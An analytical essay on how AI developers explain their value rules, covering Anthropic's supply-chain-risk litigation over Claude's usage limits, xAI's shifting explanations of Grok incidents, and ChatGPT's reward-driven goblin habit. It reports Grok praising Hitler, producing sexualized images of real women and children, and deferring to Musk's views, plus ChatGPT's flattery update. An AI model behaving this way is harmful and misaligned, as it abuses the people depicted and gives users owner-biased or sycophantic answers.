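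Suppose the company that refuses to compare political parties has a February report in which engineers recorded the model's factual errors. If executives relied on both trust and errors but gave only trust as their published reason, the October explanation adds a reason without contradicting the first. Under the *Nash* factors, the February report helps the company a great deal, but the seven-month delay, the accusations and the approaching election count against it. The people who made the rule should confirm the reason themselves, because a press officer would be in the same position as the head of the art college.

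If errors were the company's only real reason for the March rule, and somebody wrote about trust because it sounded better, the company is in the same position as Westminster council. An English court would count the admission against the company and would not let it rely on errors to justify the rule. Readers outside court should stop believing the March text, but they can be more lenient, because if they treat the correction as harshly as the original falsehood, the company has little reason to correct anything again.

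By analogy, executives who cared a little about trust but acted mainly to keep the government's goodwill would fail the misuse-of-powers test but would probably pass Roberts's. Because the company published a purpose, its critics can ask whether that was its main purpose.

Even the French rule would not let the company use facts from October to defend its March decision. If the February tests had found few errors, and the model had begun confusing the parties' records only after an August update, the argument about errors could not support the original rule.

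## Anthropic v. Department of War, mixed motives and the intent of an organization

Wilbur Ross alone decided to add a citizenship question to the census, so the judges who reviewed the decision knew whose reasons to examine. In early 2026, the president, a cabinet secretary and an under secretary each gave reasons for cutting Anthropic off from government work, and two federal courts disagreed about why the government had done it. An AI company's rules usually have several authors too, so when a developer explains a rule, it is also hard to know whose reasons to examine.

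### Two limits on the use of Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits are value rules written as contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, because it cannot see what the military asks Claude or change a model the military has installed.

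In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also argued publicly that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values. Better test results would remove the objection about reliability but not the one about democracy.

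The dispute reached a crisis within two weeks. In the table below, a "supply chain risk" is a supplier that the government may exclude because its products could endanger national security.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth meets Amodei and praises Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he will designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. |
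| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. |
| February 27 | President Trump posts an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posts that he is directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and forbids military contractors to do any business with it. |
| March 2 | Emil Michael, the under secretary who has been negotiating with Anthropic, completes a four-page memo on the risk. |
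| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two separate statutes. |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the notice. The same morning, Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal. |
| March 5 or 6 | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. |

Lin dates the last order March 5. Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, gives March 6.

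### How Judge Lin found pretext

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Lin decided the first case on August 27, 2026. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had misused section 3252, a military procurement law that Congress passed out of concern about sabotage of defense systems. She also thought the department's reasons were probably a pretext.

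Lin's first ground was the order of events. Under section 3252, officials are supposed to assess the risk and consider less drastic measures before the Secretary decides. Hegseth announced his decision on a Friday, and Michael's assessment was ready by Monday. All but one of the documents the department offered in support of the designation dated from March 2 or 3, or from the lawsuit. The exception was a contractor's report of February 26, two days after Hegseth's threat, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the department cited. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* to argue that a secretary may start with a preference, but Lin replied that the department in that case had taken six weeks to make its new decision.

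Nobody at the Department of War had documented such a concern before, either. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, when both limits were already in the terms.

The department's description of the danger also changed. On March 17, Michael told the court in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only what Anthropic might put into a new version of Claude. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

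Michael's email also showed that he was close to signing a contract with Anthropic two days after his March 2 memo had described the company as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin's order adds that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. By April, White House officials were discussing opportunities to work with the company on its new model, Mythos.

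Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, particularly the change in Michael's declarations. Lin found that his memo rested on a basic misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology, but an official can make such a mistake sincerely, and ought to drop the claim on learning that Anthropic cannot access an installed model. The original memo had also mentioned the risk of a tampered update, though less prominently, so the government fell back on a lesser reason instead of inventing a new one. The change is better evidence of how much the main reason mattered, since a department that really feared a remote shutdown in wartime would probably have asked its own engineers whether one was possible.

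The email is better evidence, but only against some of the department's reasons. It is hard to see why anyone would seek a contract with a suspected saboteur. But someone who mainly wanted the two limits removed might well make a threat, carry it out and keep negotiating. The email is consistent with both retaliation for speech and hard bargaining.

### How the court used later declarations

The government added Michael's two declarations to the administrative record, saying that they explained the department's thinking at the time more fully. Lin compared them with the memo and with each other, and counted the inconsistencies against the government. A judge following *Regents* might instead have sorted their contents into amplification of the original reasons and new reasons. The housing officer's affidavit in *Ermakov* similarly could not save the council's decision but helped to undermine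 it.

In other respects, she held the government to what officials had said at the time. Its lawyers argued that ordinary procurement rules would not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor, and she replied that Michael had not mentioned this in his memo. They also cited a leaked message in which Amodei harshly criticized the department. The department's index dated the article about the message to March 4, the day after the designation, and Lin saw no sign that officials had known of the message when they made the designation.

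Anthropic also relied on late evidence, including a declaration about how Claude works that Hegseth had never seen. Lin accepted the declaration as technical background, because the administrative record contained nothing on the subject and Anthropic had learned the grounds for the designation only after suing. She let Anthropic use Michael's email under the exception for bad faith, because she thought the record already contained significant evidence of pretext. She needed no exception for the free speech claim, because courts do not confine constitutional claims to the administrative record.

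### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On September 25 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 Act is broader, covering "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

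Katsas held that this definition requires no bad motive. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so even good reasons for Anthropic's limits were no defense. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In one incident, which Lin also discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Katsas also thought it mattered little that Anthropic cannot alter installed models, because the military will need new ones and Anthropic trains those.

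He accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. He thought the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. The panel had taken a similar view in April, when it declined to suspend the designation and called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had raised the same doubt in March, soon after Anthropic sued.

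Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. She did not think Congress had aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

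Henderson has a good point about openness, because a supplier that publishes its limits lets the customer buy from someone else, which a saboteur does not. But a model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation causes the same trouble whether or not its maker was honest. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) similarly objects that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

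Uncertainty about AI in general cannot explain why the government singled out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at oral argument. In Lin's court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The majority needed a reason specific to Anthropic, and found it in the refused term and in a dispute over a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in that operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

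### Why the rulings do not formally conflict

The two courts reviewed different designations under different definitions, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review decisions under the 2018 Act. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Lin also reviewed two measures that were not before Katsas, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal of a military contract term may explain why the military stopped buying Claude, but it hardly explains why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using it.

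The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same memo. It is hard to believe that he signed one to punish Anthropic's speech and the other only because of a contract term.

The judges also disagreed about the lack of advance notice. Katsas considered it harmless because the department later sent Anthropic its materials, received a response and on June 3 refused to reconsider. Lin declined to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Levin's worry about officials defending an existing decision supports Lin's view, since by June Hegseth had made a public commitment and had two lawsuits to defend.

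On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

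### Would the government have done the same anyway?

The standard test for a decision with mixed motives comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle, and gave two reasons. He had called a radio station about the school's dress code for teachers, which lower courts treated as protected speech, and he had made obscene gestures at students, which was not protected. The lower courts ruled for Doyle because the call had played a substantial part in the decision. The Supreme Court thought this went too far because a teacher whom the board was going to drop anyway could then save his job by calling a radio station.

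The justices therefore held that the employee must first show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the employer's decision. The employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech.

Lin applied this approach to the government. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its conduct in the press as a reason the risk had grown. These statements satisfied the first step. On the second, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way, not merely that it could have. It argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. Katsas found no causal link to speech, so in his view the second step does not arise.

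Each side could point to a time when only one of the two causes was present. Amodei had long argued for AI safety in public, and the government did nothing until Anthropic refused the contract term. But the limits had been in place for two years, and Anthropic had defended them in private emails since December. Nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the press had covered the dispute. Neither comparison is conclusive, because Anthropic did not quietly refuse a final demand at either time.

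The best evidence for the government is the ultimatum of February 24. Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it if it did not accept the term, which implies that he would not if it did. Lin noted that the dispute was already in the news by then. She also found the government's case inconsistent. Its lawyers said they feared that Anthropic would secretly tamper with Claude regardless of the contract, so signing it would not have removed that fear. This is a good reason to doubt that the department feared sabotage, but it does not establish that speech caused the designation.

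If Anthropic had refused quietly, it would probably have lost its military work and might have received some kind of designation. A government-wide ban announced on social media would have been much less likely. When the evidence is this mixed, the burden of proof can decide the outcome, and Lin placed that burden on the government at the second step.

The government sometimes meets that burden. In a 2026 case brought by a federal employees' union, the Ninth Circuit found that Trump would have issued an executive order on national security grounds despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth put their hostile remarks about Anthropic in the orders themselves.

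### Whose reasons count

Trump wrote that a "radical left, woke company" was trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Michael cited technical risks, the contract terms and Anthropic's behavior in the press.

A court could choose to consider only the reasons of the person with legal power to decide. Section 3252 gives that power to the Secretary, so Hegseth's reasons would count, including those he adopted from Michael. Trump's reasons would not count toward the designation. But Trump also ordered the government-wide ban, and some of the officials who carried it out gave no reason except his order. In one internal message, State Department staff passed on an instruction to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". Lin ruled against the agencies that had taken part without finding that their own officials had any ill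 will toward Anthropic.

That seems right, because otherwise a president could get around the First Amendment by giving the order to obedient subordinates. Employment law has a comparable rule. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when hostile supervisors set out to get a worker fired through a manager who does not share their hostility.

Lin read the three officials' statements together when she assessed the designation. Hegseth had never withdrawn his post, so she treated it as context for the formal documents. This method can be unfair, since one official's insults may discredit another's careful work. It was reasonable here because Hegseth wrote one of the hostile posts and then made the designation himself, and because Michael complained about Anthropic's publicity in his own memo. If Trump alone had attacked the company, the inference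 about Hegseth would have been weaker.

### Can a group have a reason?

In a chain of command, somebody at the top decides, but when a group decides by vote or consensus, its members may have no reason in common. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made this argument about legislatures in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). Members support a bill for different reasons, and which bill passes may depend on the order of the votes.

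Suppose three managers are choosing a rule for how a model should treat political parties. The model could say nothing about them, describe them without giving a verdict, or give verdicts on request. The policy manager prefers verdicts, then silence, then descriptions without verdicts, which the manager thinks would look evasive.

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
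| Safety | Silence | Description | Verdicts |
| Product | Description | Verdicts | Silence |
| Policy | Verdicts | Silence | Description |

Two of the three managers prefer silence to description, two prefer description to verdicts, and two prefer verdicts to silence, so every option loses to one of the others. If the managers vote first between silence and verdicts, verdicts win and then lose to description. If they start with silence and description, silence wins and then loses to verdicts. The order of the votes may be the only reason the company ends up with description, and it is not a reason anyone could give to users.

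Shepsle was right that a group's choice is poor evidence of what the group wanted. But his conclusion that legislative intent is a contradiction in terms is too strong as a general claim, because people who vote the same way often share a reason, and many sets of preferences produce no voting cycle.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit are more optimistic, arguing in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can have beliefs and goals of its own if its procedures keep them consistent and it acts on them. Consistency is hard to achieve because a group that votes separately on its reasons and its conclusion can contradict itself even if every member is consistent.

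### Four departments behind one rule

Suppose the company now has four managers who must decide whether its model should decline to say which political party is better. The safety manager thinks the model makes too many factual errors, the legal manager fears lawsuits, the product manager thinks picking a party would lose users' trust, and the policy manager wants to avoid a quarrel with the government. Each finds the other three reasons unconvincing. They would approve the rule 4–0 but reject each of the four reasons 3–1.

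List and Pettit discuss one solution, in which the group votes on the reasons and accepts whatever follows from them. The company would then have to give up a rule that all four managers support. Few companies would do that, and it is not obvious that they should, since four separate concerns may add up to a good case. But if the company keeps the rule and publishes trust as its reason, it publishes a view that three of the four managers rejected. OpenAI's Model Spec could easily contain rules like this, since staff from at least six fields give input on it.

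The *Mt. Healthy* test needs some adjustment here because none of the four reasons is illegal. A useful version is to ask whether the company would have made the same rule if trust, the published reason, had been the only one. The rule would then have received one vote out of four, so the published explanation is seriously incomplete, even though it would probably pass Roberts's test.

Critics may ask instead whether the company would have made the rule without its wish to please the government. The answer depends on how many of the four managers must agree. If all four must, the wish was decisive, because the rule fails without the policy manager's vote. If three votes are enough, the rule passes without that vote, and the company can truthfully say the wish made no difference. But it could say the same about each of its other reasons (errors, lawsuits and trust), and would end up denying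 that any of them mattered. The company would do better to publish all four reasons and explain how it reached its decision.

A company like this can also seem to change its story when it hasn't. The product manager may tell a reporter in March that the rule protects trust, the safety manager may tell another in October that it prevents errors, and both may be honest. Shifting justifications are better evidence of pretext when one person drops a reason they had treated as central, as Michael did within a week, or when each new reason appears only after critics have refuted the last.

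Amodei gave both reliability and democratic values as reasons for Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons before the designation, so neither is a post hoc reason, but outsiders cannot tell whether either would have been enough by itself. If Claude becomes reliable enough to control weapons and Anthropic still keeps the limit, reliability was probably not its only reason. If Anthropic drops the limit at that point, its concern for democratic values probably mattered less to this rule than Amodei's statements suggested.

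## Grok in 2025 and explanations issued after a controversy

Three times in 2025, xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, explained Grok's behavior by saying that nobody with authority had chosen it. Grok replies to users on Musk's social network, X, where its mistakes are public. From May 2025, xAI published Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could compare some of the company's explanations with the instructions Grok had received.

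### Three explanations in six months

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". |
| Who explained it | Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder | xAI, in an unsigned statement | Musk, then the Grok team in an unsigned post |
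| How soon | Almost at once | Two days later | The next day, then that weekend |
| The explanation | An employee changed the prompt without asking anyone. | Someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. | Grok was too easy to manipulate; then, an update had revived old instructions. |
| What outsiders could check | The instruction and its removal | The replies, but not who changed the prompt | The published prompts, but not the old instructions |

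In February, several users got Grok to reveal its prompt and found the instruction. According to Fortune (2025), Babuschkin wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He said that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point". Outsiders could not verify this. Even if he was right, the employee may have acted on a guess about what Musk would like, as people who work for a powerful founder sometimes do.

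Grok's replies about "white genocide" began early on May 14. A baseball podcast got one after asking for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said the change to Grok's prompt had violated its "internal policies and core values" and promised a review process so that employees could no longer change the prompt on their own. It did not say what had happened to the people responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted.

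That promise makes the explanation more believable but a weaker excuse. Babuschkin had disclosed in February that one employee could rewrite Grok's instructions without approval, and xAI evidently had not fixed this three months later.

The July episode is harder to sort out. PolitiFact reports that Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and announced on July 4 that xAI had improved it significantly. On Sunday, July 6, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added new lines to the public prompt. The lines, quoted in The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, told Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. The antisemitic posts followed on Tuesday. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day, according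 to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and suspended Grok's replies in the evening.

On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In a longer account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the Grok team blamed an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday. The team said that for 16 hours the update had given Grok outdated instructions that affected how it interpreted users' posts, and that Grok had echoed even extremist ones. According to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the team added that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model".

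The timing gives this account some support. The new public lines had been in place for about 31 hours before the update, so if they alone had caused the Hitler posts, the posts would probably have started earlier. But both sets of instructions were in force from Monday night, and nobody outside xAI could separate their effects or test the claim about the underlying model. One expert quoted in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training "would more likely explain this than a system prompt". Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing the company, says he worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias after the episode, according to *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026). That suggests someone at xAI had doubts about the model too, although a careful company would have checked it anyway.

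The larger weakness is that the team's apology covered how the old instructions came back but not why xAI had written them. One instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI had put a similar idea into the public prompt the day before the update. So even if the update was an accident, xAI had twice chosen to make Grok less cautious about giving offense.

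Google gave a different kind of explanation in February 2024, after its Gemini model drew historical figures, including German soldiers of the Nazi era, as people of color. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and within days Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the error on the company's blog. He said Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended. Raghavan acknowledged a value rule, gave its purpose, and said it had been applied too broadly, whereas xAI disowned the instructions it blamed. But readers could not check his account against a published prompt. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still listed Google as disclosing no system prompts for its leading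 models.

### What the published prompts added

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see the dated history of a file. xAI said the public would be able to comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok" (quoted in Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*). Until then, users had mostly learned about the prompt by asking Grok for it, which gave them no reliable date and no earlier version for comparison.

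The new record was most useful a few days after the Hitler posts. Users had noticed that Grok 4, xAI's newest model, looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the prompt, and a developer wrote in a comment there that this behavior was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was coming. The Decoder (2025) reported the comment on July 13. The comment is a clear example of a contemporaneous reason, because xAI published it inside the rule it explained.

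Two days later, xAI added that Grok had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and had then searched for what xAI or Musk thought to align itself with the company. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) matched this statement to dated changes on GitHub, including a new instruction that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis". Under the approach in *Regents*, the statement would count as amplification, because it expanded on the concern in the developer's comment. But it doesn't explain why training had produced a model that deferred to Musk, and xAI would have had to investigate the training itself to find out.

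The same record also showed a gap in the explanation of the Hitler posts. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about not being afraid to offend people does not appear in the published history. The explanation could still be true, because xAI may have written the sentence before it started publishing prompts, or kept it in code that it never published. But an update that gave Grok different instructions for 16 hours was surely a "prompt change", and the public had no chance to review it. Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and he suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it went live.

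Automatic publication would still leave out whatever Grok learned in training. BusinessGhana's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes internal guidance for tutors, the people who help train Grok, to watch for "sophistry" and "gaslighting" and to avoid answers saying that both sides have merit when they do not. These are value rules, and they may affect Grok's politics more than any line in the prompt. A reader who sees only the prompt could wrongly conclude that xAI has no such rules, or that Grok developed its manner on its own. The dated text also doesn't show who approved a change or why, unless somebody adds a comment like the one about Musk's opinions.

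xAI also seems to have stopped updating its public record of Grok's prompts. Its GitHub page showed updates to other projects in September 2026, but the last update to the Grok prompts was dated November 18, 2025. Unless Grok's instructions stayed the same for those ten months, outsiders could no longer use the repository to check a new explanation. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that xAI's online encyclopedia, Grokipedia, stopped reviewing edits that same month without telling anyone.

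### The undressed images and an apology from nobody

In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

For days xAI gave no explanation, and its only official response to reporters was an automatic email that read "Legacy media lies", according to User Mag. Many news outlets nevertheless reported that Grok had apologized. They were quoting text that Grok had generated at a user's request, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explained. The text described "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Another user asked for a defiant non-apology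 and got one, which Freezenet's *Mainstream Media Publishes More Misleading Headlines About AI* reprints. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) criticized the outlets for treating generated text as a confession.

Techdirt was right that nobody at xAI had given these reasons. But the company had contributed to the confusion by posting its real apology in July from Grok's account.

xAI first limited the image tools on X to paying users. On January 14, 2026, X's safety team announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too, DW reports. Musk said the same day that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok. Neither statement explained why xAI had released the tools with so few limits.

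Several states are now suing over that decision. In November, Virginia argued that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Its lawyers quoted published prompts in which xAI instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning that a person was underage. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that "bad actors" had misused the tool and that the company had promptly tightened its protections.

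The published prompts are useful evidence because xAI wrote them before the scandal. They show that xAI made a choice about ambiguous words, but not why. Adults do call one another girls, so xAI might have wanted to stop Grok from refusing harmless requests. If its lawyers offer that reason now without any earlier record of it, it will be a post hoc rationalization, even if it is plausible.

### Burlington Truck Lines and the agency's lawyers

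Courts have a settled rule about lawyers who supply such reasons for an agency. In the 1950s the Teamsters union was trying to organize small trucking companies in Nebraska, and its pressure led many larger carriers to refuse their freight. The small companies formed their own carrier and asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, which licensed truckers, for permission to run longer routes. The Commission granted part of the request. It could instead have ordered the larger carriers to accept the freight, but said only that the existence of other remedies did not alter the situation.

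The Commission's lawyers later argued that such an order would not have worked. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), Justice Byron White rejected that argument because the Commission had never made such a finding and he saw no substantial evidence for it. The Commission had called the larger carriers' fears of union reprisals "greatly exaggerated", which suggests that an order might well have worked. White wrote that courts "may not accept appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations" for what an agency did.

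Federal judges still quote that sentence. In *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services*, Oldham (2026) applied it to a doctor who wanted the department to reconsider a report about him in a national database. The department told him he was not eligible. In court, its lawyers said it had examined his new evidence and found it insufficient. That may have been true, but the department had not told the doctor any of this, so the court refused to consider the explanation.

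Christopher Wright complained to the Federalist Society panel that an agency's lawyers often have to answer points nobody had raised with the agency. That argument would not have saved the order in *Burlington*, because the parties had told the Commission about the other remedy and it had brushed the point aside.

AI developers can more often claim that a question is new, because nobody can predict everything a chatbot will say. Before May 2025, xAI had no reason to prepare an explanation of why Grok might answer a baseball question with a remark about South Africa. It may not be able to claim that the images raised a new question. New Mexico, which sued on December 1, alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned that Grok was prone to producing such material, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The state's press release doesn't date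 the warnings. If they came before the launch, xAI could have given a reason then.

### Lawyers and communications staff

A developer facing public criticism usually answers through its communications staff, who know different things from an agency's lawyers. The lawyers may arrive long after the decision, but they have the administrative record and time to read it. A communications officer may have helped write the rule, as OpenAI's do with the Model Spec, and so may know more about its origins than any outside lawyer. In a crisis, however, the officer has to answer within hours, using whatever the engineers have worked out so far. Haste could easily explain why Musk's first account of the Hitler posts differs from the team's later one.

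Lawyers and communications officers both want the explanation that sounds best, but a lawyer's opponent has the same record and weeks to compare it with the brief, and a lawyer who knowingly misleads a judge risks professional discipline. A communications officer answers reporters who seldom have the documents and may soon move on. Consumer protection law gives companies some reason to be accurate. Virginia, for example, alleges that X's January statements about its new restrictions were misleading because users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. But a state can bring such a case only months later, and a company can avoid most of the risk by saying very little.

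Neither group normally has the authority to make the rules it defends. Agency officials who want to rely on their lawyer's new reason have to make the decision again. At a company, a chief executive can approve a press release in a minute, making it the company's official position. Like an agency's approval of its lawyer's argument during litigation, that approval is poor evidence of why anyone made the rule. Musk had full authority when he explained the Hitler posts, but his first account was still incomplete.

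White's distrust of lawyers' reasons therefore applies at least as strongly to press statements.

### When a company's statement should count

Critics could use a test to decide whether a statement gives the decision-makers' reason. Anyone at a company may apply a reason the company has already published. For example, if a company has said that its model won't choose between political parties because users must be able to trust it, a press officer may explain that the model won't rank the parties' tax plans for the same reason. A new reason should count only if the people who made the rule confirm that it was their reason and evidence from before the controversy supports them.

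The developer's comment about Musk's opinions easily passes as the contemporaneous reason for changing the prompt. It is unsigned, but whoever approved the change presumably approved the comment too, and xAI did not have to reconstruct the reason later. Babuschkin's remark that the February employee thought the instruction "would help" fails, because he was reporting someone else's motive and offered no document to support it. Raghavan's explanation of Gemini also fails, unless Google produces an earlier record of what it wanted the tuning to achieve. That seems harsh, since he was admitting a mistake and his account fits the images Gemini produced, so a statement that fails should count as unconfirmed rather than false.

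An honest startup that keeps few records will fail this rule, and a company that plants a flattering comment in its prompt will pass it, so critics still have to look for signs of pretext.

It also needs to cover companies that say they never made the decision. Someone who wasn't consulted about a decision had no reason for it that could be confirmed. Outsiders should instead ask who was able to make the change, whether anyone had to approve it, and what the executives did once they knew. This is similar to the legal doctrine of ratification, under which an employer who learns of an unauthorized act and accepts it becomes responsible for it.

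By this standard, xAI's disavowals in February and May are fairly credible, because it reversed both changes quickly. A disavowal of the images would be much less credible, because xAI kept the editing tools running into January, through more than a week of public outrage, and at one stage limited them to paying users on X. Whatever xAI had intended in December, by then it was choosing to leave the tools available, and "bad actors" is not a reason for that choice.

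## ChatGPT's goblins and flattery, and reasons for behavior nobody chose

xAI blamed several of Grok's failures on prompts that somebody had changed, with or without permission. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two episodes in which nobody at the company wanted the behavior at all. In 2025 and 2026 ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and in April 2025 an update made it flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It is hard to see how a developer could have a contemporaneous reason for something it never chose.

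### How the goblins spread

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and the part that OpenAI has published mentions no creatures. OpenAI also trained its models for this personality, using a reward that was meant to encourage the style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit then grew in a loop:

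1. The reward favored playful answers.
2. Some of the answers that scored well happened to contain goblins or gremlins.
3. The model began to use these words more often in its practice answers.
4. OpenAI reused some practice answers as examples for the model to imitate, in a stage of training called supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model became still more likely to use the words.

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word when they checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the words may still have been rare. It writes that the goblins "did not look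 especially alarming" at the time.

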